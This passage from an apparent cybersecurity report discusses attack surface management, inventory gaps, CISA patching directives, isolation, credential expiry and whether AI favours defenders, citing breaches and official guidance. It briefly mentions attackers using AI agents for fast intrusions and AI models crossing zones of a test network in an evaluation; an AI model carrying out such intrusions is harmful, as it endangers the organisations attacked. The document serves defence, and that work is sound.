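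Investigators often have to infer that an attacker used AI. Anthropic had records of the model at work, and AWS had the attacker's own plans and code with features typical of AI, such as comments that merely repeat the function's name. The FBI looks for signs such as very fast decisions, quick changes after a failed request and immediate use of newly found credentials. Conventional attack programs can also be very fast, so some attacks that investigators attribute to agents may be ordinary automation. A patient attacker who uses AI only for planning would leave none of these signs.

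The count also depends on what security teams look for. After the FBI described Artex on 13 November, some teams probably recognised attacks they would previously have recorded as routine scanning. Technology outages were also widespread in the United States in those weeks, but Skinner reports that officials attributed most of them to technical faults. Counting every outage and breach that autumn as the work of agents would greatly overstate the rise in agent attacks.

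Investigators could make future cases much more useful by recording whether the point of entry had a named owner and whether it was in the organisation's inventory before the attack. AWS could count the compromised firewalls, but only the organisations that used them could have said whether anyone was responsible for each one. The next annual reports may not help much in understanding the autumn rise. If Verizon keeps to the same twelve months, its 2027 edition will cover only the period to the end of October 2026, before most of the attacks that prompted the CISA and FBI warnings had come to light.

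## Attack surface management and what it misses

Attack surface management is the continuous work of finding exposed assets, attributing them to owners, and ranking and fixing them. The company has to find servers missing from its inventory without knowing which they are, whereas an investigator can easily check after a breach whether the compromised server was listed. The fifth premise is that owners can't do this work before attackers reach the same assets.

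In late November 2026, Ollie Whitehouse of the NCSC called it imperative in *CTO at NCSC Summary* for every organisation to "get their external attack surface under management" and to have detection and response ready.

### From one name to a list

The search starts with seeds, which are names and addresses the organisation already knows it owns. *SoK*, a review of 93 research papers by Vermeer, West and colleagues, describes discovery as a loop in which each find can become the seed for another search.

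Suppose a retailer starts with its main web address. Public certificate logs list a certificate once issued for a careers site under the same name. The careers site runs on a rented server that also hosts the website of a brand the retailer bought in 2015. The search then repeats with the brand's name as a new seed.

Commercial attack surface management products search for an organisation's internet-facing systems automatically. NCSC's *Active Cyber Defence 2.0* (2025) describes trials of ten of them at 27 organisations, typically for 25 to 30 days each. One charity had registered a single domain and one subdomain with the NCSC's own monitoring service, and the product it tried found nearly 250 active subdomains. At a large private company, another search found more than 70 new internet addresses, 44% more than the company had listed. One organisation found that several old websites it thought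 it had shut down were still live, and took them down.

None of the organisations complained that a product had missed an asset they knew about, but this is a weak test because they could not have noticed the absence of one they had forgotten. When the NCSC compared products, both found the majority of assets, but each usually found some that the other missed.

Comparing the asset lists from two products can give a rough estimate of how many assets both miss. Suppose one product finds 800 assets, another finds 700, and 600 appear on both lists. The second product has found three-quarters of the first one's assets. If it is equally good at finding everything else, its 700 are three-quarters of a total of about 933. The combined lists contain 900, so about 33 assets are on neither. Ecologists estimate animal populations this way. The estimate will probably be too low for neglected assets, since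 an asset that is hard for one product to find tends to be hard for the other.

The NCSC concluded from the trials that no single product suits everyone. In autumn 2025 it published a buyer's guide, which Outpost24's *EASM Buyer’s Guide 2026* describes as a vendor-neutral framework for choosing a product.

### Deciding whose it is

After finding a server, someone has to establish that it belongs to the organisation. Matching by name can be misleading because, as Vermeer and colleagues point out, address registrations often still carry the name of a company that no longer exists after a merger.

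In *I’m the mess that you wanted*, Angelova, Ethembabaoglu and colleagues (2026) measured how often this kind of matching goes wrong. They searched public registration records for internet addresses whose holder's name or description included the Dutch word for "municipality". They then compared the results with lists that 292 Dutch municipalities had given to their shared cybersecurity team.

The search found addresses for 95% of the municipalities that existed in 2022, but it missed 42% of the addresses on the municipalities' own lists. Nearly a third of the missed addresses were in one block that the records attributed to an internet provider.

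Of the addresses the search found, 62% were not on the municipalities' lists. Some of these may still belong to the municipalities, because 53 had not submitted a list, some lists dated from 2013, and some municipalities may have forgotten addresses they still use. But even among the 270 municipalities in both datasets, the search found no correct address for 161, most of them small.

These errors affect searches for vulnerable machines. Using scan data from 2022, Angelova and colleagues found 67 apparently vulnerable machines at the addresses the municipalities had listed. Searching by public records turned up 221, only 14 of which were among the 67. A security team relying on those records would have missed 53 of the municipalities' vulnerable machines and investigated 207 at addresses no municipality had listed.

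The researchers used a simple keyword search. Commercial products combine more sources, so the best ones should do better, but practitioners quoted in SecurityWeek's *Cyber Insights 2026* say false matches are still a known problem with them.

A criminal who will attack anyone doesn't need to know who owns a vulnerable server with something worth stealing until it is time to demand a ransom. The owner, however, has to confirm that the server is theirs before doing anything, because they can't switch off somebody else's.

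Knowing which company owns an asset doesn't identify a person to take responsibility for it, and the company's internal records may not either. NARA OIG's *Evaluation of NARA's Information Technology Inventory* (2026), an inspection of the US National Archives, found thousands of inventory records without a user, a location or an identifying tag. Other records listed equipment as held by former employees. The inspectors traced these problems to a change of contractor.

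### What only inside records show

The table shows which of the neglected assets described so far an outside search can find, and which inside records would help with each.

| Neglected asset | Can an outside search find it? | Inside records that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Old web page under a known name | Usually | Hosting accounts |
| Server in a cloud account that one team opened | Sometimes, if a known name leads to it | Invoices and expense claims |
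| Former employee's login | No | Login system, compared with the list of leavers |
| Leaked key | Sometimes, but rarely what it opens | Cloud account's list of keys and permissions |
| Test server on the internal network | No | Network traffic records |
| Abandoned outside name that software still trusts | Rarely | Software settings and outgoing traffic |

Security teams can easily overlook purchasing data because they seldom handle it. When a team opens a cloud account without telling anyone, a small monthly charge on a company card may be the only record. John Bruggeman of the technology firm CBTS suggests in *Cyber Insights 2026* that companies also check their email, because staff usually sign up for outside services with a work address.

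Tools that work from inside the network also miss machines. Many inventories rely on a monitoring program installed on each machine. Rapid7's *Understanding your attack surface* (2024) notes that this gives detailed information about the machines that have the program and none about the rest. A forgotten server is unlikely to have it, unless somebody installed it before losing track of the server.

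The next step, ranking, also needs both views. An outside search can show how exposed an asset is, but the consequences of a break-in depend on what the asset connects to. Of two identical login pages, one might lead to a canteen menu and the other to a payroll database. To tell them apart, the owner needs a map of permissions like the graph described earlier. Without one, the owner has to rely on the product's own severity ratings, which the NCSC found varied considerably. It pointed out that sellers have a motive to rate more problems as serious, because this makes their products look useful and customers tend to ignore problems with lower ratings.

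### The American schedule

The US government has told its civilian agencies how often to repeat the search. Since April 2023, CISA's *Binding Operational Directive 23-01* has required them to:

- search automatically for assets every seven days
- begin checking all the assets they have found for vulnerabilities every 14 days
- begin sending the results to a central monitoring programme within 72 hours
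- be able to start a special search within 72 hours of a request from CISA.

A server that comes online just after one search could go a week before the next search, then up to two more weeks before its first vulnerability check. That schedule was demanding when CISA set it, but it looks slow compared with the Artex intrusions that took less than three hours.

The directive leaves out short-lived assets and online services that other companies manage. Its weekly search must cover at least all the IPv4 addresses an agency uses. This will find an unknown server on a network the agency has listed, but not a network that has dropped off the list. TalkTalk could have searched its own addresses every week and still missed the three inherited pages if nobody had added Tiscali's addresses to the list.

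In early results from June 2023, 55% of agencies were using the automated reporting that CISA wanted, against a target of 50%, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Beating Targets for Agency Automated CDM Reporting*. An agency can report promptly from an incomplete inventory, so this figure is little help in estimating how many assets the agencies had missed.

Two years later, GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025) surveyed 23 agencies about the monitoring programme. Officials at 22 said it had helped reduce their exposure. But 20 reported problems with combining data or with its quality, and 16 had trouble with their hardware inventories, such as duplicate entries. Seven had to correct the data by hand for their official security reports, and three of those had to do so every time. Five said the programme didn't help them manage cloud assets at all. These are the agencies' own opinions, so they don't measure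 how much safer the agencies became.

Inspectors can check an inventory's accuracy more directly by counting devices on site. At a veterans' medical centre in Harlingen, Texas, they found 1,544 devices on the network, according to Nextgov's *Over Half of Operating Systems at VA Medical Center in Texas are Outdated* (2022). The inventory system that the Department of Veterans Affairs used for its security plans listed only 942, or 61% as many. The department also had a count of 1,568, close to the inspectors' count, but didn't use it for the plans.

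At another of the department's centres, in Alexandria, the inspectors found fewer devices than the department did, 3,874 against 4,110, partly because nobody had told them about some sections of the network (Government Executive, 2022). Even an independent count can therefore miss devices if the inspectors don't know where to look. These are only two sites, and inspectors look for faults, so the figures don't show how accurate a typical inventory is.

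### Ninety-five per cent complete

Suppose a company has 10,000 assets and its inventory lists 95% of them, a much higher share than Harlingen's. Suppose also that 2% of the listed assets have a serious weakness, compared with 20% of the unlisted ones, because nobody patches a machine they don't know about. These figures are invented.

| | In the inventory | Missing from it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
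| Assets | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Assets with a serious weakness | 190 | 100 | 290 |
| Still weak after the company fixes 90% of those it can see | 19 | 100 | 119 |

The missing 5% of assets start with about a third of the serious weaknesses and have 84% of those that remain after the company's repairs. The company is much safer than before, but neglected assets make up a far larger share of its remaining risk. Repairs to well-kept systems also raised that share in the earlier example, where searching took little effort, but here it rises without any change in what attackers do.

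As in the earlier example, an attacker with a 1% chance of finding each of 100 weaknesses has a 63% chance of finding at least one. If the company raises its inventory to 99% complete, 100 assets remain unrecorded, 20 of them weak, and the attacker's chance falls to 18%, a larger drop than the few added percentage points of coverage suggest.

The company would struggle to know it had reached 95%. If its inventory also included 1,000 machines it had already thrown away, the list would have 10,500 entries for 10,000 assets and would seem more than complete.

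A real case at the IRS, the US tax agency, shows how many assets a small percentage can represent. MeriTalk describes an audit of more than 32,000 devices and other IT assets assigned to staff who left between April and July 2025. By November, the agency still listed 1,308 of them, or 4%, as unreturned. It later located 714, which left 594 unaccounted for. The IRS was better off than the invented company because it at least had a list of what was missing.

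### Who gains more from cheap searching

Owners should be better than attackers at searching their own systems. They start with a partial inventory, and they can log in to their machines, read their source code and invoices, and test without worrying about detection. But Vermeer and colleagues warn that an attacker can sometimes know an organisation's assets as well as the organisation does, or better, because its records are so poor.

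Several organisations expect AI to make the owners' advantages matter more. AISI and the NCSC worked together on the case for optimism, and AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* examines how AI could bring "game-changing improvements for defence", including stronger systems and better threat detection. A commentary published by RUSI, a British defence think tank, compares AI with the easy-to-use hacking tools that spread in the 2000s, when many people worried that anyone would be able to break into anything. Attackers adopted the tools, but serious defenders also used them to test their own systems. The commentary predicts that AI will follow the same course after a period in which some organisations are exposed before they can respond.

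David Chismon set out the pessimistic case in NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (September 2026). He starts from security researcher Halvar Flake's saying that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' problems are political. As Martin reports, Chismon argues that an attacking agent gets a clear signal when it succeeds, because the attack either works or doesn't. A defending agent often has no such signal. A failed attack also does the attacker little harm, whereas a bad repair can shut down the system the defender was trying to protect. A person therefore has to approve each action and answer for it. He writes that some board members would see little difference between an attack and a botched repair, except that they can't confront the attacker.

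Chismon and RUSI's commentary could both be right, because Chismon is writing about the present and the commentary is about what happens once defenders have adapted. Chismon also accepts that defenders can use AI now for low-risk work, such as summarising threat intelligence. The disagreement matters most for the period between finding a weakness and fixing it.

His objections are weak when applied to finding assets. An agent that reads invoices and checks login accounts against a list of former staff doesn't alter any systems, and a person can check the result. Owners have a large advantage because they can access these records, so cheap agents should help them at least as much as attackers.

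Fixing problems is slower, often for the political reasons Flake had in mind. In the NCSC's trials, one participant could persuade decision-makers to act only by telling them that the warning came from work with the NCSC. The Dutch study suggests how long known problems can last. Among machines at addresses the municipalities had reported as their own, more than half of those the researchers could date were running software that a newer version had replaced almost four years earlier. Few owners could claim not to know about these machines, though some of the machines may have received security fixes that didn't change the version number.

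If repairs stay slow, faster searching can hurt an owner even when the owner and the attacker speed up equally. In this invented example, the owner always finds the weakness first.

| | Owner finds it | Attacker finds it | Repair takes | Time open to the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow searching | Day 30 | Day 60 | 40 days | 10 days |
| Both search ten times as fast | Day 3 | Day 6 | 40 days | 37 days |
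| Both search ten times as fast, with quick repair | Day 3 | Day 6 | 3 days | None |

When both sides search slowly, the owner's 30-day lead leaves enough time for most of the repair. When both search ten times as fast, the lead shrinks to three days, which leaves time for almost none of it. RUSI's commentary is probably right that defenders will adopt the attackers' tools, but this won't be enough unless they also speed up repairs.

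How much agents can help with that depends on what makes the repair slow. The NCSC suggests judging an automated action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Switching off a forgotten test server affects one machine, and the owner can usually switch it back on, but the consequences are hard to predict because nobody remembers what depends on it. Most of the repair time therefore goes into investigation, and an agent can do much of this by reading traffic records and code. A person could then make the decision in minutes. Chismon's argument is a good reason to keep that person involved, but it doesn't justify weeks of delay.

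The investigation can still go wrong. Cloudflare's staff believed that four stolen credentials were unused, and an agent working from the same records might have made the same mistake. A program that runs once a year may not appear in six months of traffic. Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks says in *Cyber Insights 2026* that AI systems able to verify ownership and shut down risky assets on their own are a few years away.

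The optimists have the stronger argument about finding neglected assets, and Chismon has the stronger argument about fixing them, at least for now. But owners benefit only if they search, and attackers will search their systems either way. In the NCSC's trials, only 71% of organisations said they would use such a product in future, and cost was a major reason for the others' doubts. The NCSC also found it harder to persuade organisations to accept a free trial than to find companies willing to offer one. Many organisations worried about letting someone scan their systems, though anyone on the internet could already do so without asking.

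## Removing, replacing or isolating what is found

An owner who finds a neglected server can switch it off, update it, replace it or isolate it, and revoke its credentials. The fifth premise is that owners can't do this across enough of their systems before attackers arrive. This premise mostly holds for published flaws that already have a fix.

Qualys, which sells tools for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, supplied Verizon with more than a billion repair records for flaws that the US government lists because attackers have used them. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, reports that four weeks after a flaw joined the list, owners had not fixed 35% of instances in 2025, compared with 27% in 2024. About 9%, or 47 million, had no prospect of being fixed soon.

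Owners fixed more instances than in any earlier year, but the total had grown nearly eightfold in four years, perhaps partly because Qualys gained customers. Verizon suggested that the figures might show a "speed of light", or maximum pace, for repairs that people have to assess, schedule and approve. Abbasi concludes that no ordinary increase in staff or tools will close the gap and that companies need automated repair, an approach Qualys promotes. But an owner with limited time doesn't have to treat every listed flaw alike. The records leave out machines that nobody scans, so forgotten servers are probably in a worse state.

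### The American deadlines

CISA started its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2021. Federal agencies had to fix the listed flaws by set dates and report their progress, but SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* notes that CISA did not penalise those that missed the dates. On 10 June 2026 CISA (2026) issued a new directive that merges this rule with an older one on internet-facing systems. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* sets out the four questions that now decide how urgent a repair is:

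- Can outsiders reach the system?
- Is the flaw in the catalogue?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Would the attacker gain total control of the system, or only partial control?

If a flaw meets all four criteria, the agency has three days to fix it and must check whether an intruder has already used it. Less urgent flaws have deadlines of two weeks or two months, according to Paubox's *CISA orders agencies to patch the most dangerous flaws within three days*, and the least urgent can wait for the system's next major upgrade.

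This sorting makes the work look more manageable. At one large agency that CISA studied, 1% of flaws fell into the three-day group and 60% could wait for an upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. An agency with 10,000 open flaws and the same proportions would have to fix 100 of them within three days. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the catalogue, expects three-day deadlines to come up often and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them. Agencies must start following the new deadlines on 7 December 2026, so there are no results yet.

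The flaw in Equifax's dispute portal would probably have met all four criteria. Even a three-day deadline would have been too late to stop the first intruders, who arrived two days after the government's alert. But a company following today's rule would have looked for signs of the break-in and closed the flaw about two months before the theft began.

The catalogue would not have helped with TalkTalk's inherited pages, Optus's coding mistake or Colonial's unused login, because it lists flaws in published products. The directive partly covers such cases by requiring agencies to tag every asset that outsiders can reach and confirm their list of exposed addresses each quarter.

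The rule also applies to companies that sell cloud services to the government. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that certifies them, tells them to assume that attackers can automate an attack unless they have evidence to the contrary. A provider that can't fully fix a flaw may instead make it unreachable from the internet.

### Updating

An update protects against the flaws its maker knows about, and it is usually much cheaper than a new system. The NCSC's December standard requires internet-facing systems to be patched within hours, whereas CISA allows three days. Few organisations could meet the NCSC's standard by hand. Morey Haber of the security company BeyondTrust says in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”* that companies often scan for flaws only monthly, so a three-day deadline could pass before they noticed the flaw.

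The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA (2026), says the main delay is now procedural, because the committees that approve changes can't meet in the few minutes a fast attack may allow. It also expects more frequent updates to interrupt services more often.

Updates don't help with a flaw nobody has reported, and they can't fix an organisation's own code unless its programmers write them. Attackers can also tamper with a trusted supplier's update, which ENISA says is becoming more common, and installing updates automatically would then let the attacker in sooner. For most internet-facing systems, tampering is still a smaller risk than updating late, since attackers can use a published flaw against everyone who has not updated.

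### Switching off

Switching a system off protects against every flaw in it, including those nobody has found. The NCSC puts disconnection first in its December advice. KBY Technologies reports that the agency wants owners of systems that have to stay online to ask whether they know what is exposed, whether they maintain it quickly enough, and whether they can detect suspicious activity and isolate and recover the system.

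The main difficulty is finding out what depends on the system. A cautious owner can block its connections for a few weeks, keep it ready to restore, and see whether anyone reports a problem, though this could miss a job that runs once a year.

An owner who gives up a rented server should delete its address record first, so that no outsider can take over the abandoned name.

### Replacing

When people still need an unsupported system, its owner eventually has to replace it. In February 2026 CISA ordered civilian federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices, such as firewalls, routers and VPN gateways, which sit where a network meets the internet. CISA's *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026), written with the FBI and the NCSC, warns that state-backed attackers use unsupported devices to reach the modern systems behind them.

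Agencies had until 5 May 2026 to report their unsupported devices. Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices* reports that they have a year from the directive to remove those already past support and 18 months to remove the rest they have identified. GovCIO Media & Research's *CISA Tells Agencies to Remove These Vulnerable Edge Devices* adds that within two years they must have a process for tracking such devices continuously. CISA has not published its list of affected products, so a private company that wants to follow the rule must check each maker's support dates itself.

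A year is a long time to keep an unsupported firewall when an agent can turn a published flaw into an attack in a day. In the interim, CISA advises installing the last supported version, which fixes only the flaws known at its release.

A new system can be neglected too. The British Library's remote-access server was a replacement, but it lacked multi-factor authentication. Equifax was already replacing its portal when the attackers broke in. Replacement removes the old risk only when somebody switches the old system off, and project budgets often don't cover that step.

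### Isolating

Isolation leaves a weak system running but limits which machines can connect to it. ENISA argues that owners can still reduce the risk to legacy systems by dividing the network into separate zones, tightening settings, monitoring, and modernising in stages. It rejects the idea that AI has automatically made these systems "undefendable".

Real attacks give this some support. Equifax had not separated its databases, so intruders got from three of them into 48 more. Cloudflare's access controls, by contrast, kept an intruder away from customers' systems. The Astra models did cross the separate zones of AISI's Zero Energy network, but they had hours to do it and nobody was trying to stop them.

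One forgotten connection can defeat the isolation, as happened with the router on that network. Owners need to test isolation by trying to reach the protected system from an ordinary laptop, because the network diagram may be wrong.

The NCSC also suggests moving many internet-facing systems behind a company VPN or a central login service. That leaves fewer systems exposed but makes a weakness in the VPN much more serious. CISA says state-backed attackers exploit VPN gateways, among other devices, and Colonial Pipeline's intruders got in through an old VPN profile.

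### Giving every credential an owner and an expiry date

An ordinary key works until somebody cancels it. An expiry date makes a key safe to forget, because it stops working unless somebody renews it. Nearly two-thirds of the leaked secrets that GitGuardian confirmed in 2022 still worked in January 2026. All of them would have stopped working by then if they had been set to expire after 90 days.

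Replacing credentials every 90 days is still too slow to stop a thief who uses them quickly. The intruder at Cloudflare began using the stolen credentials 27 days after the theft at Okta. If Cloudflare had replaced each credential every 90 days, one stolen at a random point in that cycle would have had a 70% chance of still working 27 days later. A one-hour token would have expired by then, but programs can use such short-lived tokens only if the company has automated their renewal.

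Credentials that expire when nobody is responsible for them cause failures of their own. An expired certificate stopped Equifax from inspecting encrypted traffic, and a manual key change contributed to Microsoft's outage. Someone has to be warned before a credential expires and know what will stop working when it does.

Expiry is less useful for passwords that people memorise, because staff who have to keep changing them tend to choose predictable variations. The NCSC prefers passkeys, which are login secrets that stay on a person's device, and recommends multi-factor authentication where passkeys aren't available. Both need a person to log in, so they would not have helped with keys that programs use, such as the one Beacon appears to have published.

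### Hospitals and industrial systems

Some owners can't easily switch off, update or replace old equipment. A hospital can't switch off a scanner its patients need, an update might interrupt their care, and a replacement may take years to fund and install. Nextgov reported that more than half of the operating systems at the veterans' medical centre in Harlingen were outdated. Under CISA's edge-device directive, agencies don't have to install an update immediately if it would break a mission-critical function.

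ENISA expects critical services to weigh the chance that an automatic update breaks something against the chance of a breach. The invented figures below compare installing an update at once with testing it for two weeks first. In this simplified example, testing catches every faulty update.

| | Office email server | Patient monitoring system |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a breach during testing | 3% | 3% |
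| Cost of a breach | £1 million | £5 million |
| **Expected cost of testing first** | **£30,000** | **£150,000** |
| Chance that an untested update fails | 2% | 4% |
| Cost of a failed update | £50,000 | £5 million |
| **Expected cost of updating at once** | **£1,000** | **£200,000** |

The office should update at once and the hospital should test first. If isolating the monitoring system during the test cuts the chance of a breach to 0.5%, the hospital's expected cost of waiting falls to £25,000. Isolation is therefore most valuable to the organisations that are slowest to update.

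Specialised equipment has the advantage of behaving predictably. If a scanner only exchanges data with its control computer and an image archive, the hospital can block all other connections and treat any attempt to contact a third machine as suspicious. This is harder with an office laptop, which may contact hundreds of machines in a day. An intruder could still reach the scanner through the archive, so the archive needs better protection than its contents alone would justify.

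Factories and pipelines have a similar problem. Although the ransomware had hit only its office systems, Colonial shut its pipeline because managers couldn't tell how far the intruders had got. Separate networks may not keep a service running unless the operator can confirm during an attack that the separation has held. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warns that Britain faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. Many replacement programmes will take longer than that, so their owners need isolation and monitoring now.

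### Whether AI makes the debt cheaper to repay

AI that can attack old software might also help its owners repair it. Tests can try only some of the inputs a program might receive, whereas formal verification uses a computer-checked mathematical proof to show that the program behaves as specified for every input within stated limits. Such proofs once took experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open source libraries.

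The team converted the libraries' existing random-input tests into formal specifications. Claude then had to prove that the compiled programs would not crash on any input up to 64 megabytes. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, says the proofs total about 180 million lines and that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of errors during the work.

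This is strong evidence that AI has made one expensive kind of repair much cheaper. The guarantees cover 239 test entry points and a modelled computer running Linux, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They rule out crashes and memory errors, but an API that gave every customer's records to any visitor, as Optus's allegedly did, could still meet them.

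The savings will probably come first in code that many organisations share. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, a blog post by astrangeattractor, describes two options for investment. One involves programs on the scale of a million lines. The other, which is lower-risk, is to verify widely used programs of under 200,000 lines, with concrete plans for getting the verified code adopted. Those plans matter because a verified library doesn't help a forgotten server unless someone installs it there.

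Custom software is harder to replace because somebody has to decide what the replacement should do. A company that asks an AI model to rewrite a 1970s credit application will get new code quickly, but must then work out which oddities of the old program were mistakes and which its customers rely on. OpenNET reports that Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python programming language in Rust, a language that prevents many memory mistakes. That is encouraging, but Python's rules are public and well documented, unlike those of most old business programs.

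AI-written code could also add debt. ENISA warns that technical teams will struggle to check AI-generated patches well enough to keep new vulnerabilities out. It treats this as a problem to prepare for and does not measure how often it happens. The total number of flaws also depends on how much code people produce. If AI halved the number of flaws per line but led a company to write three times as much code, it would have 50% more flaws.

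AI-written programs may also create debt in Cunningham's original sense, a gap between a program and what its team understands. His team's program drifted away from their understanding, but nobody on the staff may ever have understood a program that an agent wrote in an afternoon. Its author may also leave behind a server and several keys. On balance, AI probably reduces debt in well-maintained shared libraries. It may increase debt in small internal tools without a clear owner, though this is largely a guess.

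### When an intruder gets in anyway

The results on Zero Energy, which had no forgotten server to remove, are the best reason to think that good upkeep is no longer enough. They support adding detection, containment and recovery, but give little reason to abandon upkeep. Martin reported in November that the NCSC still says best practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen.

ENISA advises organisations to design their systems assuming that an intruder is already inside. It cites industry research that found a median time of 72 minutes from break-in to data theft. Cloudflare's team disabled the intruder's account 35 minutes after its alert, which would be fast enough to interrupt many thefts. But that alert came nine days after the intruder's first attempts, so a quick response helps only if the alert comes early.

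According to research that ENISA cites, organisations in 75% of breaches had logs that should have revealed unusual behaviour, but the signs were scattered across different tools. Removing old systems also makes such signs easier to spot, because fewer machines produce fewer logs and false alarms.

The person on duty also needs permission to disconnect systems. If they have to wake a director at 3 a.m. before disconnecting a server, an agent may finish its attack first. An organisation can decide in advance which systems that person may disconnect without asking.

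Backups let an organisation restore its services, but they can't make stolen records secret again. Restored applications also need a system that can run them, which many of the British Library's old applications no longer had. Owners of legacy systems should therefore practise a full restoration as well as keep backups.

### Which measures to take first

The table ranks the preventive measures by the breaches and tests in which each would plausibly have helped.

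| Rank | Measure | Would probably have closed the way in | Might have closed it or limited the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Switching off or disconnecting what isn't needed | TalkTalk, Optus, Colonial, FortiGate firewalls | Midnight Blizzard, university network |
| 2 | Multi-factor authentication | Colonial, Snowflake, Midnight Blizzard, FortiGate firewalls | British Library |
| 3 | Credential owners and expiry dates | Colonial | Snowflake, Cloudflare, Microsoft's 2016 key, Midnight Blizzard, Beacon |
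| 4 | Fast updating | Equifax | TalkTalk, Zero Energy |
| 5 | Isolation | Midnight Blizzard | Equifax, British Library |
| 6 | Replacement | None | TalkTalk, British Library |

The top two places have the best support because investigators documented the unneeded pages and the missing login checks. The entries in the last column are judgements, as is the order from third place down, which would change if one or two cases moved. Detection isn't ranked because it works after an attacker has got in and could have limited the damage in nearly every case.

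These cases also overrepresent neglected assets and credentials, because people cite them to illustrate those problems. But in Verizon's broader data, more than twice as many breaches began with exploited vulnerabilities as with credential abuse, so fast updating of internet-facing systems should move up to second place, though this is again a judgement.

The NI Cyber Security Centre's *How Frontier AI Is Changing Cybersecurity* summarises the NCSC's advice in five steps and lists legacy systems before login controls. The breaches suggest strengthening login controls first, partly because a company can add a second login check in weeks but may need years to replace an old system.

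The evidence supports a fairly demanding minimum for an ordinary organisation. Every internet-facing system should have a named owner and a reason to be online, and should get urgent fixes within three days, preferably within hours. Unsupported systems should come off the internet now, even if their replacements are years away. Every credential should have an owner, every key should have an expiry date, and every remote login should require a passkey or second check. Somebody should be able to disconnect a compromised system at any hour.

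Owners can't fix every weakness at that pace, so the fifth premise still holds. But it is weaker for the assets that matter most here, because deleting an unused page or cancelling an old login takes a decision and some checking rather than a long engineering project.

Small organisations will find it hardest to provide round-the-clock cover. ENISA expects some of them to move more of their systems to cloud companies, which can afford night staff. The charities that used Beacon had already handed their records to a specialist supplier, so organisations that make this move should ask their supplier who owns its keys and when those keys expire.
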